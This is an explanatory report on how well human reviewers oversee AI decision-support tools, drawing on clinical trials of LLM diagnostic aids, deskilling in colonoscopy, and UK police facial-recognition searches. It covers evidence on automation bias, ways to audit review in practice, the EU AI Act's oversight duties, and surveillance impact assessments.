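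The dermatology doctors relied on the system more successfully. Each doctor answered a question alone, saw the system's answer with the passages it cited, and could then revise. Chanda and colleagues report that doctors who had been wrong adopted right advice 64.3% of the time, and doctors who had been right resisted wrong advice 64.6% of the time. These rates don't fit directly into the formula because they cover only cases in which either the doctor or the system was right, but not both. The published counts supply the missing numbers. The system was right in 644 of 736 decisions (87.5%), and doctors finished with the right answer in 577 of those (89.6%). Doctors also finished with the right answer in 31 of the 92 decisions where the system was wrong (33.7%). The formula gives 0.875 × 0.896 + 0.125 × 0.337, or 82.6%, which is the accuracy the trial measured.

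It can also give a rough idea of how accurate doctors would be with a stronger model. The trial used Llama 4 Scout, which a clinic can run on its own computers. With GPT-5, the same software scored 93.0% on the benchmark that supplied the questions. If doctors relied on that version at the same rates, their accuracy would rise to about 85.7%, but they would trail the system by seven percentage points instead of five. The doctors might trust a better model more.

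Doctors relied on the system much more when its citations seemed to support its answer. When they had been wrong and the system was right, they adopted its answer in 77% of cases if they thought at least one cited passage supported it, and in 34% if they saw no support. But they resisted wrong advice in only 8 of 23 cases when a citation seemed to support it, and in 23 of 25 otherwise. These numbers are small, and nobody randomly assigned good and bad citations. Still, buyers can't assume that adding sources makes a tool safer, because a passage about the right disease can seem to support an answer that is wrong.

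The pooled estimate of the benefit to doctors has changed little as studies have been added. *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 15 studies published up to June 2025 and found an improvement of 0.20 standard deviations. An update to June 2026, summarised in Yesil Science's *AI helps doctors make slightly better diagnoses* (2026), included 42 studies and found an improvement of 0.22. If doctors' scores have a standard deviation of 24 points, as in one trial's pilot study, either figure is a gain of about five points.

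Meanwhile, the systems have improved. In October, Revell (2026) reported in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* that Microsoft said its system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. Microsoft has an interest in that result, and comparing a system with doctors doesn't show what doctors would do with its advice. The pooled figure includes many older studies, and trials published in 2026 often tested models that were already behind the best. There is still little evidence about how much the strongest current models help doctors.

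Less experienced people tend to gain more from a system's suggestions. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions helped less experienced doctors but not specialists, and biased suggestions removed much of the gain. A hospital that tests a tool only on its specialists may therefore reject it even though it would help junior doctors.

### Two studies of one tool in Kenya

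Most of these trials used written cases, but Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, has tested AI Consult with real patients. The tool uses GPT-4o to read a clinician's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician must acknowledge a red warning but may ignore its advice.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 patient visits with 106 clinicians. Penda had randomly given half the clinicians in each clinic access to the tool. Outside doctors, who did not know which clinicians had it, rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits. They found diagnostic errors in roughly 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, a 16% reduction. They found treatment errors in roughly 49% of visits with the tool and 57% without it, a 13% reduction.

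OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study, chose the raters and took part in the analysis. The raters did not know which clinicians had the tool, which limits the effect of OpenAI's interest on their ratings. However, they judged care from written notes, and the tool encouraged clinicians to write longer ones, so some of the improvement may be better record-keeping. About 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better eight days later, compared with 4.3% of the others. That difference was not statistically significant, and about 60% of patients gave no answer.

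At the start of the study, clinicians with the tool left a red warning unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about as often as colleagues for whom the tool ran silently. Penda then coached them and showed each clinician how they compared with their peers, and the share fell to 20%. The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4% in the first month to 13% afterwards. Penda also made the software faster during the first month, so coaching may not explain all of the improvement.

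A team of mostly outside researchers then ran a trial that measured patient outcomes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinicians at Penda to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinicians did not.

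After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the effect reversed, with the odds of treatment failure an estimated 23% lower with the tool. The adjustment matters because the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without it, while another contributed 90 with it and 585 without. Neither the unadjusted nor the adjusted result was statistically significant, and the trial is compatible with a range from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

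The benefit in the trial may have been small partly because clinicians often did not fully follow sound advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 92% of them mostly or entirely sound, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in another 57.3%. The experts considered 71.6% of the clinicians' decisions about the advice unjustified. This is *under-reliance*, the opposite of automation bias. A test that used only wrong advice could have missed it, because clinicians would have done well by rejecting the advice.

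Unlike Penda's earlier rollout, the trial added no incentives to use the tool. A hospital that wants the earlier study's results would therefore have to pay for the coaching as well as the software.

### Losing skill

How well staff do without a system can change once they have used it for a while. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel with a camera. At four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths, the researchers compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Across 1,443 procedures by 19 experienced doctors, the share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

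Nobody randomly assigned patients or periods, so differences between the patients or a change of season could explain some of the decline. Doctors may also have switched the software on for the patients they considered most likely to have growths, which would leave fewer growths to find in the other patients.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI software. They counted the procedures in which the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

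| Doctors | Before | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more growths while they had the software. Neither group's results after its removal differed significantly from those before, but the uncertainty range for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%, so the study could have missed a fairly serious loss of skill. Pedersen and colleagues also note that the Polish doctors were still using the software for other patients during the measured period, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Both studies are consistent with a loss of skill that fades after doctors stop using the software.

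Even a temporary loss of skill would matter, because doctors have to rely on their own skills if the software fails. Doctors who are worse at finding growths may also be worse at noticing when the software misses one. A deployer can test for this loss by measuring how well staff perform before the system is introduced, and then giving them a random sample of cases without it every few months.

### How these experiments can mislead

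Real errors may be too rare to study, so experimenters often add deliberate ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography experiment in which 12 of 40 AI suggestions were deliberately wrong. Adding errors gives a usable estimate of how often people follow wrong advice, but it can make a system that improves decisions overall appear to worsen them.

Suppose operators follow 95% of right advice and 40% of wrong advice. In a test where 30% of the advice is wrong, they raise accuracy from the system's 70% to 84.5%. With a real system that is right 99% of the time, the same behaviour lowers accuracy from 99% to 94.7%. The tester should therefore use the real error rate in the formula. The reliance rates may also change, because people who notice many errors become suspicious, and people who see one error a month may stop checking. To measure how often operators follow wrong advice in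 their ordinary work, a force could plant one wrong match per 100 searches over several months, with a safeguard that removes it before anyone acts on it. If 40 operators each handle 500 searches, that gives 200 planted errors, enough to estimate the rate to within about seven percentage points, or somewhat worse because some operators will be more careful than others.

Volunteers may differ from the staff who will use the system. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) recruited doctors through social media links over five days in January. Doctors who respond to such links are probably more interested in AI than average, and have chosen a time when they aren't busy. A deployer should draw participants at random from its own rota and test some of them at the end of a shift.

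The same trial planned for at least 35 doctors in each group, enough to detect a difference of 16 points. Detecting the five-point gain typical of the pooled studies would take more than 300 doctors in each group. A trial of ordinary size that finds "no significant difference" may therefore have missed a real benefit.

Short trials can miss how habits develop. At Penda, the benefit grew as clinicians learned to use the warnings, and a trial that stopped after the first month would have found little effect on treatment errors. But towards the end, the clinicians who most often ignored red warnings were getting worse again. Boredom, trust and workload could change the reliance rates over a year, so a deployer should repeat the measurement.

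Many decisions also have no known right answer. Two doctors independently rated 1,387 of the Kenyan visits, and their agreement about whether the diagnosis contained an error was only 0.23 on a scale where zero is chance and one is perfect. When Korom and colleagues used language models as raters, the measured reduction in treatment errors rose from 13% to about 20%. The models agreed with doctors slightly better than doctors agreed with each other, but a language model may rate notes higher when clinicians have revised them in response to another model's feedback. That is a reason to give more weight to the human raters.

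Having several raters judge each case would reduce the noise. Leaving out disputed cases would also reduce it, but would remove the cases where advice might matter most. Measuring patient outcomes avoids relying on raters' judgement but requires a much larger trial. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

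### Whether to keep a human check that lowers accuracy

When the system alone scores higher, the simplest argument for removing the human check is that more people would get the right decision. In the dermatology trial, accepting every answer from the system would have produced 36 more right answers in 736 decisions than letting doctors choose. A check also takes time. In the first Penda study, the median visit lasted 16 minutes with the tool and 13 without it. A weak check can also make managers feel safer than they are, while the operator takes the blame for errors that few people would have caught.

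One argument for keeping the operators' check is that accuracy counts every error equally. Suppose a face search returns 1,000 candidates, of whom 900 are the right person, and operators rely on it at the rates in the first example. By checking, they miss 45 offenders and spare 30 innocent people. Accuracy falls, but the check is still worthwhile for anyone who thinks that pursuing an innocent person is more than one and a half times as bad as missing an offender. Most people probably think so, at least when the innocent person is locked up.

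The system may also be less accurate in ordinary use than its score suggests. *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (LaGrego, 2026) reports a study in which a model beat less experienced clinicians but not experts. If a faulty update cut the accuracy of the system in the first example from 90% to 60%, operators with the same reliance rates would raise the accuracy of the final decisions to 69%. Their checking therefore gives some protection against faults, but it lowers accuracy by 1.5 points when the system is working normally.

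People can also catch errors that don't show up in an average. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists found clinically significant invented details in 6.5% of a model's responses. Cardiologists who worked with the model usually noticed them, and their assessments contained fewer errors overall. They had the patient's test results, so they could check the model's responses. A face-search operator with only two photographs and a score has much less information for checking the system's result.

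For this reason, changing the check is often better than keeping it as it is or removing it. A police force could let operators reject a candidate but never promote one below the threshold. It could ask them to record their own judgement before the score appears, so that they have to look at the faces first. It could also give them information that the software lacks, such as whether the candidate was in prison on the day of the offence. The force can test each change as an extra condition in the same experiment, and keep those that lead operators to follow wrong advice less often without rejecting too much correct advice.

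The case for removing the human check is much stronger where mistakes do little harm and can be reversed. If a tool sorts a hospital's incoming letters by department more accurately alone than with clerks reviewing its choices, the hospital can check a random sample instead of every letter. But someone wrongly arrested can't recover the time spent in custody. A police force should therefore keep a human decision before an arrest, even if that reduces accuracy somewhat, but it should also know how many wrong matches its operators actually stop.

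## Checking that human review happens as claimed

An experiment shows how well operators judge matches when researchers give them time and clear instructions, but not whether they work that way day to day. In practice, the claim that a trained person checks every output can be false in several ways. Staff may have missed or forgotten the training. They may skip the check when busy, or know too little about the case to disagree with the software. A colleague may also act on an output that a reviewer has rejected.

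Even a check that takes place can fail. SmarterArticles' *Facial Recognition in Shops* (2026) describes how staff at a Sainsbury's supermarket in south London told a customer, Warren Rajah, to leave after the shop's facial recognition raised an alert about someone else. A member of staff had looked from her phone to his face, looked again and nodded to her colleagues. Sainsbury's said the fault was not in the technology, which may be true of the model. But the check by staff is part of the deployed system, so a retailer that counts it as a safeguard has to include its failures in the system's record.

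### The Home Office's claim and the inspection

In December 2025 the Home Office published the National Physical Laboratory's finding that the national face-search algorithm was biased. According to the UK government's summary, police forces were confident that their training and working practices protected people from the bias. The summary didn't include the share of wrong candidates that operators reject. The government also announced an inspection by HMICFRS, supported by the Forensic Science Regulator, who oversees the quality of forensic science in criminal cases.

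Few people outside the Home Office and the police could have challenged the claim earlier. Documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained show that the bias had been known about for more than a year. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, had heard of it only the week before, so it couldn't have asked earlier whether reviewers made up for the bias. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called it disappointing that the ICO hadn't heard sooner, given its regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies.

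Police arrested Alvi Choudhury the month after the Home Office gave its assurance. Thames Valley Police defended the arrest by citing the officers' own visual assessment, one of the practices meant to protect him.

HMICFRS published its findings in November 2026, after inspecting police forces and the National Crime Agency, which investigates serious and organised crime. Some investigators had treated search results as evidence or acted on them without enough corroboration. The inspectors found investigators relying too much on matches in only a few cases. That counts in the police's favour, but without a rate nobody can tell how many people were affected. The inspectors did not seem hostile to the technology, as Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* reported that the same inspectorate had told forces in April 2025 to "fully exploit" retrospective searches.

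The inspection also indicates how much work the reviewers do. According to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a summary by a company that sells face-comparison software, UK police ran 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% of them, about 215,600, returned at least one possible match for somebody to judge. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner found that 2% of Police Scotland's searches ended in a positive match. If the same share applied across the UK, about 5,900 searches would have done so, and reviewers would have had to reject every candidate in the other 209,700 searches that returned possible matches.

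This estimate is rough, because the Scottish figure is from 2023–24 and other forces may submit better pictures. But it shows how much depends on the reviewers. If they wrongly passed on a candidate in 1% of those 209,700 searches, investigators would receive about 2,100 wrong names a year.

### Whether review can correct a bias

The Home Office claimed that human review protects people from the *bias*. Even perfect attendance at training would not have established this, because a check that removes the same share of errors for everyone leaves the bias in place.

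In the laboratory's test, at a threshold of 0.80, the algorithm produced false positives in 5.5% of searches for Black people and 0.04% of searches for white people. If reviewers rejected nine out of ten wrong candidates in both groups, the rates would fall to 0.55% and 0.004%. Far fewer innocent people would come to the attention of investigators, but the rate for Black people would still be nearly 140 times the rate for white people.

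Reviewers would shrink that ratio only if they were better at rejecting wrong candidates from the groups that the algorithm confuses most. There is reason to expect the opposite, because psychologists have found for decades that people are worse at telling apart faces from ethnic groups other than their own. If a mostly white team rejected 95% of wrong white candidates but 80% of wrong Black ones, the rates would be 0.002% and 1.1%, and the ratio would rise to 550.

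Those rejection rates are invented, and real ones might be more reassuring. A force could measure them by planting wrong candidates from each group in operators' queues. Without that measurement, the force can say that review reduces the number of errors, but not that it corrects the bias.

### What the data protection audits found

The ICO approached the same safeguards through data protection law. *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), which the ICO posted in March, describes audits of live facial recognition at Essex Police and retrospective searches at Leicestershire Police. Essex had already paused its live deployments after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias. When a force stops using its own system before an audit, that is better evidence of working oversight than a written policy.

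By August 2026 the ICO had audited five forces and made 107 recommendations, and an audit of the Metropolitan Police followed in November. The August report found that forces met the expected standards in some areas but that compliance was "inconsistent overall", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight for staff*. The ICO wanted clearer senior oversight and accountability, better training, staff who understood their roles, and clear records of which personal information forces used, where it came from and who received it.

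Compliance was higher for live facial recognition than for retrospective searches, as Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports. One likely reason is that a live deployment has a date, a place and an officer in charge, whereas anyone with access can run a retrospective search from a desk. Retrospective searches led to the arrests in South Wales and Southampton, so compliance is weaker in the kind of use where human review has visibly failed.

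The total of 107 recommendations, about 21 per force, is a poor measure of danger because one might concern an out-of-date form and another an untrained team. A force could also comply with all of them while its operators kept accepting incorrect matches, because data protection law mainly governs how an organisation handles information. But the ICO and HMICFRS, which have different remits, both found problems with training, which makes it harder to dismiss the investigators' confusion as a few individual lapses.

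Without a record, the force can't show that anyone checked a match, even if someone did. Choudhury had to complain to learn that software had flagged him, and nobody can properly investigate such a complaint without a record of who reviewed the match and why.

### Checking review in a workplace

An assessor can start at a desk by checking the workload against the staff available. According to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's figures, the Metropolitan Police ran 31,078 searches of the national database in 2023–24, or about 85 a day. If a proper comparison took ten minutes per search, the force would need about 14 hours of operators' time every day. If the rota provided only five hours, the human review could not be happening as described.

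The next check is *time per case*, taken from the software's own logs. Junior doctors who sign 20 of DischargeDraft's letters in 15 minutes spend an average of 45 seconds on each, too little to compare a page of text with a patient's record. The investigative newsroom ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report.

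Averages can also hide hurried work. If a reviewer spends 20 seconds on each of ten cases and half an hour on another, the average is about three minutes. Some quick decisions are sound, since a reviewer can reject a candidate who is clearly the wrong age at a glance. The assessor should therefore look at the fastest acceptances, where a hurried decision could lead to an arrest.

*Observation* shows what the logs leave out, such as two people sharing a login or a reviewer asking a colleague for the answer. The assessor should watch whole shifts, including the last hour. People take more care when watched, so the assessor should also compare the timing logs for observed and unobserved days. If reviewers spend four minutes per case under observation and one minute otherwise, they are capable of a more careful review than they usually give.

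*Logged reasons* are useful only if they are specific. "The ear lobe is attached in one picture and free in the other" shows that somebody looked. If 400 entries out of 500 read "visual check complete", those entries don't show that anyone did. Reviewers should record reasons for accepting an output as well as for rejecting it, because a tired reviewer will probably accept more if a rejection takes a written paragraph and an acceptance takes one click.

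In *blind re-review*, a second person judges a sample of the same cases without seeing the first decision or the software's score. A random sample of 300 Police Scotland searches would include only about six positive matches, so the assessor should re-review all 81 positive matches and a separate sample of the rejections. The overall rate of agreement is misleading when one answer is so common, because two reviewers who each rejected 98% of searches at random would still agree about 96% of the time. Disagreements about accepted matches are more informative. Since the same lookalike can fool two careful people, the sample should also include some cases with known answers.

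*Interviews* about workload and blame help to explain the other results. Someone outside the reviewers' chain of command should carry them out and promise not to name anyone. Reviewers can describe what happened the last time they rejected a match that turned out to be right, and the last time they accepted one that was wrong. If the first led to a complaint from a detective and the second had no consequences, they have learned to accept matches. The interviewer should also talk to the people who receive the outputs, because software logs don't record what officers believe. Asking ten investigators what they think a search result is takes an afternoon, and it could have revealed the misunderstanding that HMICFRS found.

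### Reading an override rate

The *override rate* is the share of a system's outputs that reviewers reject or change. Managers like it because the software can calculate it automatically. But very different workplaces can have the same rate, as in these invented examples with 1,000 outputs each.

| Workplace | Wrong outputs | Overrides | Wrong outputs caught | Right outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
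| Careful reviewers, good system | 20 | 20 (2%) | 19 | 1 |
| Inattentive reviewers, poor system | 200 | 20 (2%) | 18 | 2 |
| Careful reviewers, poor system | 200 | 200 (20%) | 190 | 10 |
| Distrustful reviewers, good system | 20 | 200 (20%) | 16 | 184 |

With an override rate of 2%, one wrong output gets past the reviewers in the first workplace and 182 in the second. A supplier could present the first two rates as proof that the system is accurate, and a deployer could present the last two as proof that the reviewers are independent. Either claim might be right, but the override rate alone is not enough to support it. In the Nairobi clinics, a manager who saw only the override rate might have praised the clinicians' independence, when they were often ignoring valid warnings.

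Face searches also need a careful definition. By the estimate above, reviewers reject every candidate in about 97% of searches that return any. Most of those rejections may be easy, so the high rate doesn't necessarily show that reviewers are vigilant. The South Wales operator, for example, presumably passed over many faces before choosing the one ranked 32nd.

The rate is more useful when an assessor compares it across cases that should differ. Attentive reviewers should reject more candidates when the submitted picture is blurred than when it is sharp. If the two rates are the same, the reviewers are probably not looking closely at the pictures. An assessor can make this comparison without knowing the correct answers, so a force could run it on last year's searches. Only re-review or planted cases can show which individual overrides were right.

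### Ten false alerts and no arrests

Good outcomes in a small number of cases do not show that human review is reliable. Officers arrested none of the ten people whom the Metropolitan Police's live cameras wrongly flagged in the year to September 2025, but this is weak evidence about what will happen to the next hundred.

Let *p* be the chance that a false alert leads to an arrest. If the alerts are independent, the chance of ten in a row without an arrest is (1 − *p*)¹⁰. The highest value of *p* that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

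(1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

The true rate of arrest could therefore be as high as about 26%, though the calculation doesn't show that 26% is likely. The shortcut of dividing 3 by the number of cases gives 30% because it is less accurate for small numbers. A true rate of 50% would produce a run with no arrests only about once in a thousand times. But a check that fails in a quarter of cases could still produce this result, as could one that nearly always works.

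The upper limit also depends on which cases are counted. Officers did not stop four of the ten people, so an assessor who wants to know what happens after officers approach somebody can count only six cases, which raises the limit to 39%. To bring the limit below 5%, a force would need 59 false alerts without an arrest, which would take about six years at the Metropolitan Police's rate. Several forces could reach 59 sooner by pooling their cases, but the combined figure could hide a bad record in one of them.

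None of these cases provides much evidence about retrospective searches. An officer who stops somebody in the street can compare the person's face with the photograph and ask for identification before deciding what to do. In a retrospective search, the reviewer sees only pictures, and officers may have already decided to make an arrest before they reach the person's home.

### What the EU AI Act requires

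The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for systems that it classes as high-risk, including many used in policing, though these duties do not apply yet. They will not bind British police, but they are the best-known attempt to write the idea into law. Article 14 requires the supplier to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. In proportion to the risk, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

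- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- stop the system safely.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires the deployer to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An investigator who mistakes a search result for evidence would fall short on competence, however well the software was designed.

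Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Separate checks catch more mistakes. If each reviewer accepts 20% of wrong candidates and their mistakes are independent, both accept 4%. If the second reviewer sees the first decision and goes along with half of the first reviewer's mistakes, both accept 10%. An assessor should therefore check whether the second reviewer's screen shows the first decision. EU or national law can waive the two-person rule for police, border, migration and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate, so the rule may not apply where a wrong match does the most harm.

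The list in Article 14 is mostly about what reviewers are able to do. The article sets no minimum share of errors that they have to catch. Reviewers might still approve everything even if a supplier provides a clear override button and an honest warning about automation bias. A deployer would still need the workplace checks to know whether its oversight works.

### Whether oversight rules protect bad tools

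In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 such policies and argued that they can make matters worse. He found that they rely on people to notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes, which the evidence suggests people do badly. He also found that they make faulty or controversial algorithms acceptable, because officials can answer any objection by saying that a human makes the final decision. Green added that this lets agencies and suppliers escape responsibility, which falls on the people overseeing the algorithm.

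The shop cases give some support to that last point. SmarterArticles also describes Byron Long, whom staff at a B&M store in Cardiff accused of stealing £75 worth of goods on an earlier visit. On that visit he had bought and paid for a £7 packet of cat treats. Facewatch, which supplies the facial recognition in both shops, called each case human error. If every failure is classed as human error, none will be recorded against the technology, however many customers staff throw out.

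Reviewers miss many mistakes, but they do catch some, particularly in face searches, where software alone would give investigators a wrong name most of the time. Green's claim that people are poor at oversight is too sweeping for this task, in which reviewers discard almost everything they see. However, discarding an obvious mismatch is easier than rejecting a good lookalike.

Another reply is that a rule gives outsiders something to enforce. Police policy said that results were only intelligence, so HMICFRS could criticise investigators who treated them as evidence. Without such a policy, Choudhury's lawyers would also have less to cite. This is a good argument for keeping the rule, but it assumes that somebody inspects compliance, and an inspection after the arrests does not help the people already held.

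Green would still allow human oversight, but he would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, and to show evidence that its planned form of oversight works, before the public or its representatives approve it. The independent watchdog that the Home Office announced in November 2026 could demand such evidence from police forces if the new law gives it the power.

The events in Britain fit Green's second criticism better than his first. The Home Office used human review to justify continued searches with an algorithm it knew was biased, eleven months before the inspectors reported on how officers handled the results. The bias had been known for more than a year by then, ample time to plant a few hundred wrong candidates in operators' queues and count how many they accepted. Until a force has that count, it should set a threshold high enough that fewer innocent people depend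 on the reviewer. Judging by the laboratory's figures, this would probably lose few correct identifications when the pictures are clear.

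## Assessing surveillance and other harms to people who never use the system

Better thresholds and more careful reviewers protect people whom police might mistake for somebody else, but not people whom the software identifies correctly. According to the Home Office, police at the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival used facial recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching the conditions imposed on them. The other 79 were presumably identified correctly too. Many people will think all 86 stops were worth making, but that is a judgement about surveillance that even an error rate of zero would not settle.

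Greater accuracy can make the harm worse. Radiya-Dixit (2022) warns in *A Sociotechnical Audit*, a Cambridge University report on police facial recognition, that better performance might perfect the technology as a tool of mass surveillance. For example, a government that wants a list of everyone at a demonstration would find software that misses no faces much more useful than software that misses half of them.

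### Five harms and the evidence for each

| Harm | How it happens without any wrong match | Evidence that can show it |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of anonymity | Police can find out where someone was and with whom | Number and position of cameras; whether staff can join up records from different cameras |
| Deterred speech and assembly | People avoid a march because they expect police to identify them | Behaviour with and without surveillance; surveys, which are weaker |
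| Uneven targeting | Cameras mostly stand where one ethnic group lives | Locations compared with crime rates and with who passes by |
| Spread to new purposes | A watchlist of violent suspects grows to include visa overstayers | Dated versions of the policy; the logged purpose of each search |
| Unlawful retention | Software recognises someone from a picture that police should have deleted | Stored records compared with their deletion dates |

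Anonymity depends mostly on the number of cameras and on what happens to the records. If police scan faces at one street corner in 20, chosen at random, someone who passes ten corners a day would pass a camera on about 40% of days. With cameras at one corner in five, that would rise to 89%. The Metropolitan Police's system deletes unmatched faces, so police can't currently use it to reconstruct a commuter's movements over a week. An assessor can check that setting, but a later policy could change it without adding any cameras.

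*Deterred behaviour* is harder to measure, because nobody can count the people who stayed away from a march. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016), one of the best-known attempts, tracked monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects from January 2012 to August 2014. Average views fell by about 20% after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks made the US government's online surveillance front-page news. The trend in monthly views also changed from rising to falling.

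The study recorded what people did, which is better evidence than what they say they would do. But nobody randomly assigned readers to learn about surveillance, and interest in terrorism also rises and falls with the news. Page views don't show who stopped reading or why. The study was about secret surveillance of people at home, so its results can't predict how many protesters a marked police van would keep away.

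Evidence closer to facial recognition is weaker in another way, because it relies on what people say they would do. In a 2019 survey for the London Policing Ethics Panel, which advises the city's mayor, 38% of people aged 16 to 24 said they would stay away from events where police used facial recognition. Some of them would probably have gone anyway. If a police force used its cameras on randomly chosen days to measure their effect on crime, it could get better evidence by also announcing those days and counting visitors. The counts would still be weak evidence about demonstrations, where people have more reason to fear identification.

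*Uneven targeting* can produce figures that seem to justify it. Suppose two districts each have one wanted person per 1,500 passers-by. Police arrest 60 people after scanning 90,000 faces in the first district, and seven after scanning 10,000 in the second. Anyone who sees only the arrests will think the first district has about nine times as many wanted people, and may send the cameras back there. An assessor therefore needs the number of faces scanned in each place, and ideally a sample count of who walks past.

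*Spread to new purposes* has been easy to see in Britain this autumn. The Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026) describes official documents on using live facial recognition for administrative immigration enforcement. Kaelynn Narita of the3million, which represents EU citizens in the UK, warned that errors in official records could wrongly flag people. Even a correct face match could therefore lead an officer to pursue someone who has the right to be in the country. Privacy International (2026) noted that the Metropolitan Police began a six-month trial in November that gives 100 officers facial recognition on their phones. Each use needs its own assessment, because an officer with a phone can identify people in places where a van with warning signs would not park. A new purpose isn't always worse, though, since the force's watchlists can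 also include missing people.

*Unlawful retention* is the simplest of the five to prove, because a rule sets the deletion date. *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026), the High Court judgment on the force's live cameras, gives the force's deletion periods as 24 hours at most for a watchlist and, with some exceptions, 31 days for footage. An auditor could add a volunteer's picture to a watchlist and look for it two days later, including in the backups. HMICFRS found forces keeping custody images past their deletion dates, so a written rule is poor evidence of deletion.

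### An early checklist

Radiya-Dixit's audit was an early attempt to turn such concerns into questions that outsiders could ask a police force. Its four parts cover legal standards, technical reliability, human decision-making, and expertise and oversight. Each answer is a yes or no, scored as 1 or 0, with an explanation. Radiya-Dixit revised the questions after speaking to 35 people in policing, government, universities and civil society.

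In 2022 she applied the audit to live cameras in South Wales and London and to a phone app in South Wales. All three failed to meet the audit's minimum standards. South Wales Police had used live facial recognition at a peaceful protest, and the ethics body overseeing its trials appeared to have no independent expert in human rights or data protection. The Metropolitan Police had published neither a bias evaluation before its trials nor the ethnicity of the people arrested as a result.

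The audit uses only public information, so police forces lose points for secrecy, and a zero may reflect a test that the force ran but did not publish. Adding up the answers would be a mistake, because a missing translation would count as much as a missing legal basis. Radiya-Dixit treats a good result as a minimum, not as permission to deploy. That permission requires an impact assessment, in which somebody weighs the harms against the purpose.

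### Working through an impact assessment

Suppose a police force wants to run live cameras in a town's market square for six months, with a watchlist of 15,000 people. The square has a bus station, a mosque and regular demonstrations. Assessors should take the steps in order and stop as soon as one fails.

**Legal basis.** British police using live facial recognition rely on common-law powers, human rights and data protection law, and their own force's policy. In the 2020 *Bridges* case, the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had used the technology unlawfully because its policies left officers too free to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to put the cameras. The force therefore needs to publish rules on both before anyone applies to use the square.

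To establish necessity, the force has to show that the cameras are likely to find people it is looking for. High crime in the square is not enough. The British Transport Police trial led directly to no arrests, so a force with a similarly narrow watchlist would struggle to show this.

The Metropolitan Police's policy says that an officer should not authorise a facial recognition deployment if less intrusive methods could achieve the same objective. To test this, the force could check how many of the last 100 people it arrested after an alert had an address on file that officers had not recently visited. If 60 did, officers might have found many of them by visiting those addresses, without scanning anybody. These visits can also intrude, as one at dawn may frighten a whole family, so the assessment should compare who bears the burden of each method.

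**Proportionality.** The benefit has to justify the intrusion on everyone scanned. In the Croydon pilot, the cameras scanned about 2,700 faces for each arrest. People may disagree about whether that is justified, and the answer probably depends on whether the arrests were for rape or for missed court dates, so the assessment should list arrests by offence and outcome. It should also apply a stricter standard to sensitive places. The Metropolitan Police's policy counts hospitals, schools, polling stations and places of worship as inherently sensitive, so a camera that covers a mosque door needs a much stronger justification than one facing a bus station.

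The force should consult worshippers, traders, protest organisers, young people and victims of crime while it can still change the plan, and publish their objections and what it changed in response. A survey can't replace this, because 80% of the town could approve while most of the other 20% would stop going to the mosque, and the overall approval figure wouldn't show that harm.

Each safeguard should address a particular harm. Immediately deleting the scans of people who match nobody on the watchlist protects their anonymity. Switching the software off during demonstrations protects freedom of assembly, but protesters can't see whether it is off, so officers should also cover the cameras. The system is less likely to spread to new purposes if its watchlist categories are fixed and it has an end date. Publishing every location, with the number of faces scanned there, lets outsiders check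 for uneven targeting.

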